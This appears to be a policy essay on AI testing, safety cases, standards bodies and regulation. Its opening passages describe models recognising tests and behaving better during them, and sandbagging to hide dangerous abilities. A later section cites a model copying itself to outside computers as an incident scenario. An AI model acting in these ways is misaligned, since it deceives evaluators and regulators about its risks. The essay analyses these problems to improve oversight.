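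Suppose regulators test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 90 of the dangerous models and passes all 900 safe ones. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.1%. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well during it, those 50 pass, along with 5 of the other 50, so 55 of the 955 models that pass are dangerous, or 5.8%. If every dangerous model detects the test, all 1,000 pass and 10% are dangerous, the same share as before the test.

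It is uncertain how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects mixed findings. When researchers ask, leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. In some experiments, recognising a test changed how safely a model behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied, and in others the effect was small or absent. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning won't always reveal the recognition.

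A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most for company policies and laws that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, because a model that hid its knowledge of weapons would appear to need fewer safeguards.

Even a test that no model recognises as a test can't prove that a rare failure will never happen. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure, all of them typical of real use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds that people and models may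 look for the conditions under which safeguards fail, so past averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

### What a safety case is

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases rather than relying on test scores alone. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

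A safety case for the hiring tool might start with the claim that employers can use it without wrongly rejecting many more suitable people from one group than from another. This would depend on smaller claims: that the test applicants resemble real ones, that recruiters can spot and reverse mistakes, and that the seller will notice if error rates rise. Each needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A reviewer who knows that recruiters overturn almost none of the tool's decisions could challenge the second of these claims even if every test score were correct.

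A developer might argue that an advanced model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, or that safeguards would prevent harm even if it tried. If the model can recognise tests, the first argument assumes that it did not hide its abilities during them, and is incomplete until the developer shows this. A safety case makes that assumption explicit, unlike a table of scores.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies them. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Most proposals focus on whether to release a finished model. A plane, they write, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. They want a safety case to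 begin before training and continue until the model is retired.

They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely justifies a decision the company has already made. Some AI researchers doubt for similar reasons that safety cases are worth the effort, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but a company in a hurry to release a model has a strong incentive to write a safety case that merely justifies the release.

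The lack of a standard makes this harder to prevent. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around a safety case, but general-purpose models have no equivalent. Under the Code of Practice, one company could justify a release with a detailed argument reviewed by outside experts, and another with test results and a short conclusion. The AI Office would have no agreed list of requirements to check the second document against.

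A standard could also do damage by turning successful arguments into fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to do this, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system and change with it. A standard could instead require an explanation for each claim, an independent review and an update after major changes, while leaving the argument itself to the developer. It would still have to address how much risk is acceptable, which the Code leaves to companies.

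### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Their report does not recommend either course. The dilemma resembles the one that Collingridge described in 1980.

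People who favour early action point out that evidence of a severe risk may arrive only with the disaster. Massachusetts passed its boiler law only after the Brockton explosion. Waiting also does not guarantee better evidence, because companies control access to their models and may have little reason to publish bad results. Anthropic acted on incomplete evidence with Claude Opus 4, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons. Those companies could still sell their models, so the precaution cost them much less than a ban would have.

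One argument for waiting is that poor rules can last a long time, as the unchanged compute thresholds suggest. If legislators had written a popular benchmark into the AI Act, companies would now have to report a score that has almost no bearing on weapons or loss of control. They might also neglect better tests in order to improve that score. Reuel and colleagues' warning about small companies also applies, because small companies can less easily afford to comply with a rule that turns out to be useless.

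Whether to act early depends largely on which mistake is easier to reverse. This favours early action on the most severe risks, because a legislature can repeal a bad testing rule, though often slowly, but cannot undo a large number of deaths. The case for early action is less clear for the hiring tool, since regulators can measure the harm as it happens, but people wrongly rejected rarely get another chance at the same job.

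Legal duties to keep test records and give evaluators access produce evidence even if the first tests prove poor. A legal pass mark needs much better evidence, because a wrong one can approve dangerous systems and block safe ones. The standard for robustness is still missing, which shows that neither time nor legal pressure has solved the measurement problem so far.

### How far the law has changed research

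The AI Act has most clearly affected which questions some researchers study. Neither COMPL-AI nor Bench-2-CoP would exist in its present form without the Act. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) published six outside studies to inform its work on general-purpose models. One examines when a modified model should count as a new one, which matters mainly because it determines who has legal duties. Another, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside measures of ability to identify risky models.

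It is harder to show that the law caused the wider growth in safety testing. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 46% of safety benchmarks dated from 2023. The EU did not agree on duties for general-purpose models until December of that year, so the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause.

Governments have also influenced research by funding it. The US National Science Foundation, with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, began a programme on safe learning systems that selected its first projects in 2023 and 2024. No law required companies to run the tests the programme studied. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers in the programme and others, argues that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a particularly good subject for public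 funding.

International agendas show influence in both directions. Researchers drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) at a conference supported by Singapore's government, and they included safety cases in it. Feakins and colleagues note that its definition of safety cases came from two earlier research papers. On this subject, at least, researchers set the direction before governments endorsed it.

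The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to models, which may prove to be the law's most important contribution to research. The United States relies on companies' consent. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for government tests of advanced models. Such a framework can start quickly, but a company with something to hide can refuse to be tested.

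More tests do not necessarily mean better evidence. Navaie examined ten papers on AI safety and alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for research that companies may use to justify releasing a model. Navaie also worries that companies could use published research as a substitute for showing that they comply.

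There is no good evidence yet that the Act has pushed companies towards easy tests, partly because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. But a company that must report an evaluation and may choose the method has a clear incentive to choose one it expects to pass, because that saves money. COMPL-AI's privacy benchmark, on which every model scored perfectly, would be an attractive choice.

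Regulators could make tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, so that developers could not train models on the rest. Secrecy would be difficult in a harmonised standard, because the Commission must disclose any standard that forms part of EU law. A standard could instead publish the rules for writing and scoring the questions and let an independent laboratory keep the questions secret. Companies would have to trust the laboratory, and someone would have to check that its questions measured what the law required.

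## Ways of keeping research, standards and law in step, 2024 to 2026

To deal with late standards, the EU considered adopting common specifications or tying rules' start dates to the standards' completion, but did neither. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed many other remedies, few of which create legal duties. Some bring people who test models into standards work earlier, and some let outsiders check what companies report.

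### Safety institutes as a route into standards

AI safety institutes have technical staff and, as government bodies, no product to protect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) therefore proposed that they help write standards. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes by then, but these had done little standards work. The paper criticised ISO and IEC for working slowly, since they usually revise a standard only every five years, and for charging for most of their texts. It rated three groups of countries whose institutes could work on standards together.

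| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad group like the members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Methods for studying how models work inside |

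These ratings are judgements, but the trade-off behind them is plausible. Countries with similar values can agree on a threshold quickly, but countries that had no say have little reason to accept it. The paper proposed that all three groups work in parallel.

What followed looks most like the first group. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and tested models together, including AI agents in July 2025. In February 2026 the network published what its members agreed on about automated evaluations, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. This was 15 months after the network formed, less than half of ISO's default schedule for a standard. But the published points are guidance, and following them gives a company no legal protection.

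The institutes' missions have also changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would no longer focus on bias, so the seller of the hiring tool can expect little help from it. The American institute became CAISI that June. The network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing continued. In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which the European committee's list of major projects does not mention by name.

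Still, a standards committee needs contributors for several years, and a government can redirect its institute in a day. The changes also make the second group less likely, because China has reason to distrust tests from an American agency instructed to look for weaknesses in Chinese models.

### First drafts from NIST

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write what it calls "zero drafts" of standards. The agency asks the public for comments on a subject, writes a first text and offers it to a standards body, which can change it and must still put it through the usual votes. The early subjects included the testing of AI systems and the documentation of datasets and models. Researchers had proposed such documentation seven years earlier, in the form of datasheets and model cards.

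A zero draft addresses the slow start of committee work, when volunteers with other jobs have no text to work from. The history of EN 18286 gives an idea of how much time this could save. About 29 months passed between the Commission's request and the public enquiry, and almost another year passed before citation. If a ready text had halved the first period, the standard would have taken about 26 months instead of 41. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the committee spent part of those 29 months waiting for the final Act and would still have received many of the 1,100 comments its members sent in.

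Anyone can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee. This suits university researchers, who have time to send NIST two pages of criticism but not to spend half a day a week on committee work for three years.

Whoever writes the first draft also gains influence, because a committee tends to argue about the text it is given. Experts in JTC 21 protested when a small group took over their drafts in October 2025, and members of an international committee could likewise object to a text from one government. The White House's instructions to cut references to diversity from NIST's risk framework might also lead other countries to wonder what a NIST draft on bias had left out.

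### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which the authority that will later enforce the rules supervises a company's tests. The seller of the hiring tool would agree a plan with the authority, run its tests and receive a report at the end. The bodies that assess the tool must take this report into account favourably. If the seller follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the tests, but it remains liable if it harms an applicant.

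Regulatory sandboxes help when a legal duty exists but nobody yet knows what compliance requires. The regulator sees real error rates before it has to judge them, and the company learns how the regulator interprets "appropriate".

Singapore has run a sandbox for evaluating generative AI since October 2023. Spain opened a pilot sandbox before the AI Act was final, admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and used the experience to write 16 guides for companies. The Act gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but the Digital Omnibus extended the deadline. Member states were still comparing their experiences at a meeting in November, according to Uuk.

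Testing twelve systems can show that a rule is unclear, but twelve is too few to settle how a whole industry should measure bias. The companies that volunteer may also be better prepared than others. And if one country's authority accepts a ratio of 1.25 between error rates while another insists on 1.1, sandboxes will produce the national differences that European standards are supposed to prevent. Publishing the lessons, as Spain did, reduces that risk, but following a guide does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

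### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The AI Act's Scientific Panel gives researchers a more direct way to influence enforcement. Its independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model. These alerts could partly make up for the limits of the compute threshold, because the panel can flag a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

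An alert does not itself oblige a company to do anything, and the Commission may decide not to act on it. The panel also cannot demand information from a company directly and has to ask the Commission to do so. If the experts see only what developers publish, they will find it hard to warn about a model that a company uses internally without telling anyone.

The Commission called the panel's special meeting in October 2026 after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, so the meeting did not test the alerts. A better test would be an alert about something the Commission did not already know.

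### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a company's internal records can find things that outside experts cannot. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Nobody could have established this from public benchmark scores alone. The finding matters for regulation because faster progress gives standards committees even less time to write standards.

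Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions kept readers from checking the main grounds for METR's conclusion, so they had to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. The AI Office could use its own powers to request the full text, which would help with enforcement but would not help other researchers reproduce the result.

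There is some evidence that METR kept its independence. In a separate review that November, it said that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected of future models, and it may have reached the decision without METR. An auditor that depends on a company for access also has to consider whether the company will invite it back after a harsh report.

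A law can remove that dependence by making audits compulsory, as New York City did for hiring software in 2021. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, explain that an employer there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups, the kind of calculation that gave 0.95 for the hypothetical tool. The city sets no limit on the result, so an employer can publish a bad figure and keep using the tool.

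Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers for the required notices and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Requiring audits is therefore of limited use without a clear definition of what needs auditing and someone to check compliance.

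In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standing American-led organisation that would vet advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, charges them for it and answers to a federal regulator. Such a body could pay for the specialists that governments struggle to hire, but it would also give the largest developers strong influence over the tests that their smaller competitors must pass.

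### A common format for risk information

Companies that sell in several countries often have to describe the same risks several times. By 2024, Faveri and Marchant had counted more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American laws and regulations. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. Each law would still set its own limits, but regulators everywhere could take the figures they need from the same file.

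At a minimum, the file would report bias, energy use and the origins of the training data. A distilled model's file would refer to the file of the larger model it learned from. This could help regulators find distilled models that compute thresholds miss.

Wasi and colleagues cite a precedent from software security. Since a 2021 presidential order, suppliers to the US government have had to list the components of their software in a standard format. The practice spread through government purchasing, without a treaty. An AI manifest could spread the same way, becoming compulsory only for those who want public contracts.

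The proposal is less convincing on what the figures mean. A seller must report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups, but may choose which. One seller of hiring tools could report the ratio of selection rates, 0.95, and another the ratio of error rates, 2.25. Both files would be valid and machine-readable, but a regulator could not use them to compare the tools. Wasi and colleagues require sellers to explain their choice because no definition of fairness is universally correct. A regulator can therefore see where sellers disagree about how to measure fairness, but the format does not settle which measure they should use.

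They also admit that their other example, the link between Europe's data protection law and the security standard ISO 27001, fits AI imperfectly. The standard covers how an organisation works, while a manifest has to describe how a model behaves, which can change with a new kind of prompt. They warn that incumbents can turn standards into trade barriers, and want free tools so that small companies can afford to comply.

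### Agreeing on a response before an incident

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is about what happens when prevention fails. Company safety policies say little about how a developer will work with cloud providers, power companies, governments or competitors if, for example, a model copies itself to outside computers. These organisations might have to discuss their plans for the first time during an emergency.

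Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan setting out what would trigger its response, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and exercises and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, such plans could have settled whom OpenAI would call first and who could shut down the computers involved.

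Companies have little reason to prepare enough on their own. Suppose a plan costs a developer €10 million and prevents expected damage of €40 million, of which only €4 million would fall on the developer. Society gains €30 million, but the developer loses €6 million. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped contributing when they did not know how close they were to a disaster, even though they all wanted to avoid it.

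The same incentives could undermine the registry. A company can file a vague plan to keep its options open, while a precise plan gives competitors and regulators something to hold against it. Mengesha would reward good plans with access to public contracts and computing power, and make companies put up money they would forfeit if they failed to act. These measures would create real duties, but they need a law or an authority with a large budget. The registry does not yet exist, so there is no evidence on whether filed plans would work in a crisis.

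### How many countries have research, standards and law

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They worked for a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. One of the three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel.

Qiao and colleagues answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it on 22 indicators, from S (highest) to D (lowest). To earn a grade, a country had to meet particular conditions rather than accumulate points. For some indicators, these conditions included proof that an authority had acted. The researchers treated S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

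| Indicator | Least that a country needs for an A | Share of the 24 with A or S |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | National AI standards, full membership of SC 42, and a certification scheme, recent updates or a published plan | About two-thirds |
| Law and policy | An AI-specific rule or a bill before the legislature, and an investigation or decision about a particular AI product | More than half |
| Safety research | A national research body or programme, a recent official report, and dedicated funding or an official method of assessing risk | Nearly half |

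Based on these shares, the number of countries with all three could in principle be anywhere from none to 11, since nearly half of 24 is at most 11. It is probably closer to 11, because the 13 high-income countries did better overall and were stronger in both rules and safety research.

Standards come first partly because that condition is the easiest to meet, since a country can adopt an ISO text word for word, while a research body needs scientists and money. Results were weakest for practical work, with only about a quarter of the countries having stable arrangements for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. These shares do not describe the world as a whole, because the sample was not random and a "no" can simply mean that the researchers found no public evidence.

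*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the EU in more detail. It scores each government's laws, guidance and funding programmes as a whole, and cites the provision that supports each score. This avoids judging the United States by its lack of a general AI law when state laws and NIST's guidance serve some of the same purposes. But the method measures only what governments have written down, not how they enforce it, so a law such as Colorado's first AI act could score well until its replacement passed.

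### The Paris Call

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea but did not help work out the details. The main argument for an international agreement is that a country that slows down alone falls behind, just as a company does.

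On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. The additional governments were the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, and the missing company was Japan's Sakana AI.

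The signatories want a common framework and technical standards for evaluating advanced models. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make the results easier to compare. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that gives them wide discretion to decline.

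None of this is legally binding. The declaration also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but hardly any such standards exist for general-purpose models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It also sets companies no deadline, although the Seoul commitments of 2024, which were voluntary too, did.

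### The United Nations and Canada's proposed board

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot oblige any country to take part. The timetable is also very short. The EU needed 39 months for the AI Act, even though its members were used to making laws together.

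The UN has some of the institutions needed to keep research, standards and law in step. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss it, though neither can make rules. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva that month. The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that 20 countries called for stronger oversight in September 2026, while the United States rejected any push to regulate AI. China has backed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting safe AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it.

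Canada wants a Technology Stability Board, which is still only a proposal and creates no duties. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a safety organisation with other governments in September, and several campaign groups have since asked EU leaders to support the board. On 3 December Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

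The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board cannot compel anyone either. Its members agree on standards for banks, write them into their own laws and review one another's progress. In 2015, for example, it agreed how much loss the largest banks must be able to absorb, and the EU, Britain and the United States then made versions of that rule binding. An AI board could turn shared standards into national duties in the same way, without a treaty. But bank regulators had decades of experience measuring capital and losses, whereas an AI board would have to recommend limits on risks that researchers are still learning to measure. Its standards would also have little effect on the leading American developers unless the United States joined.
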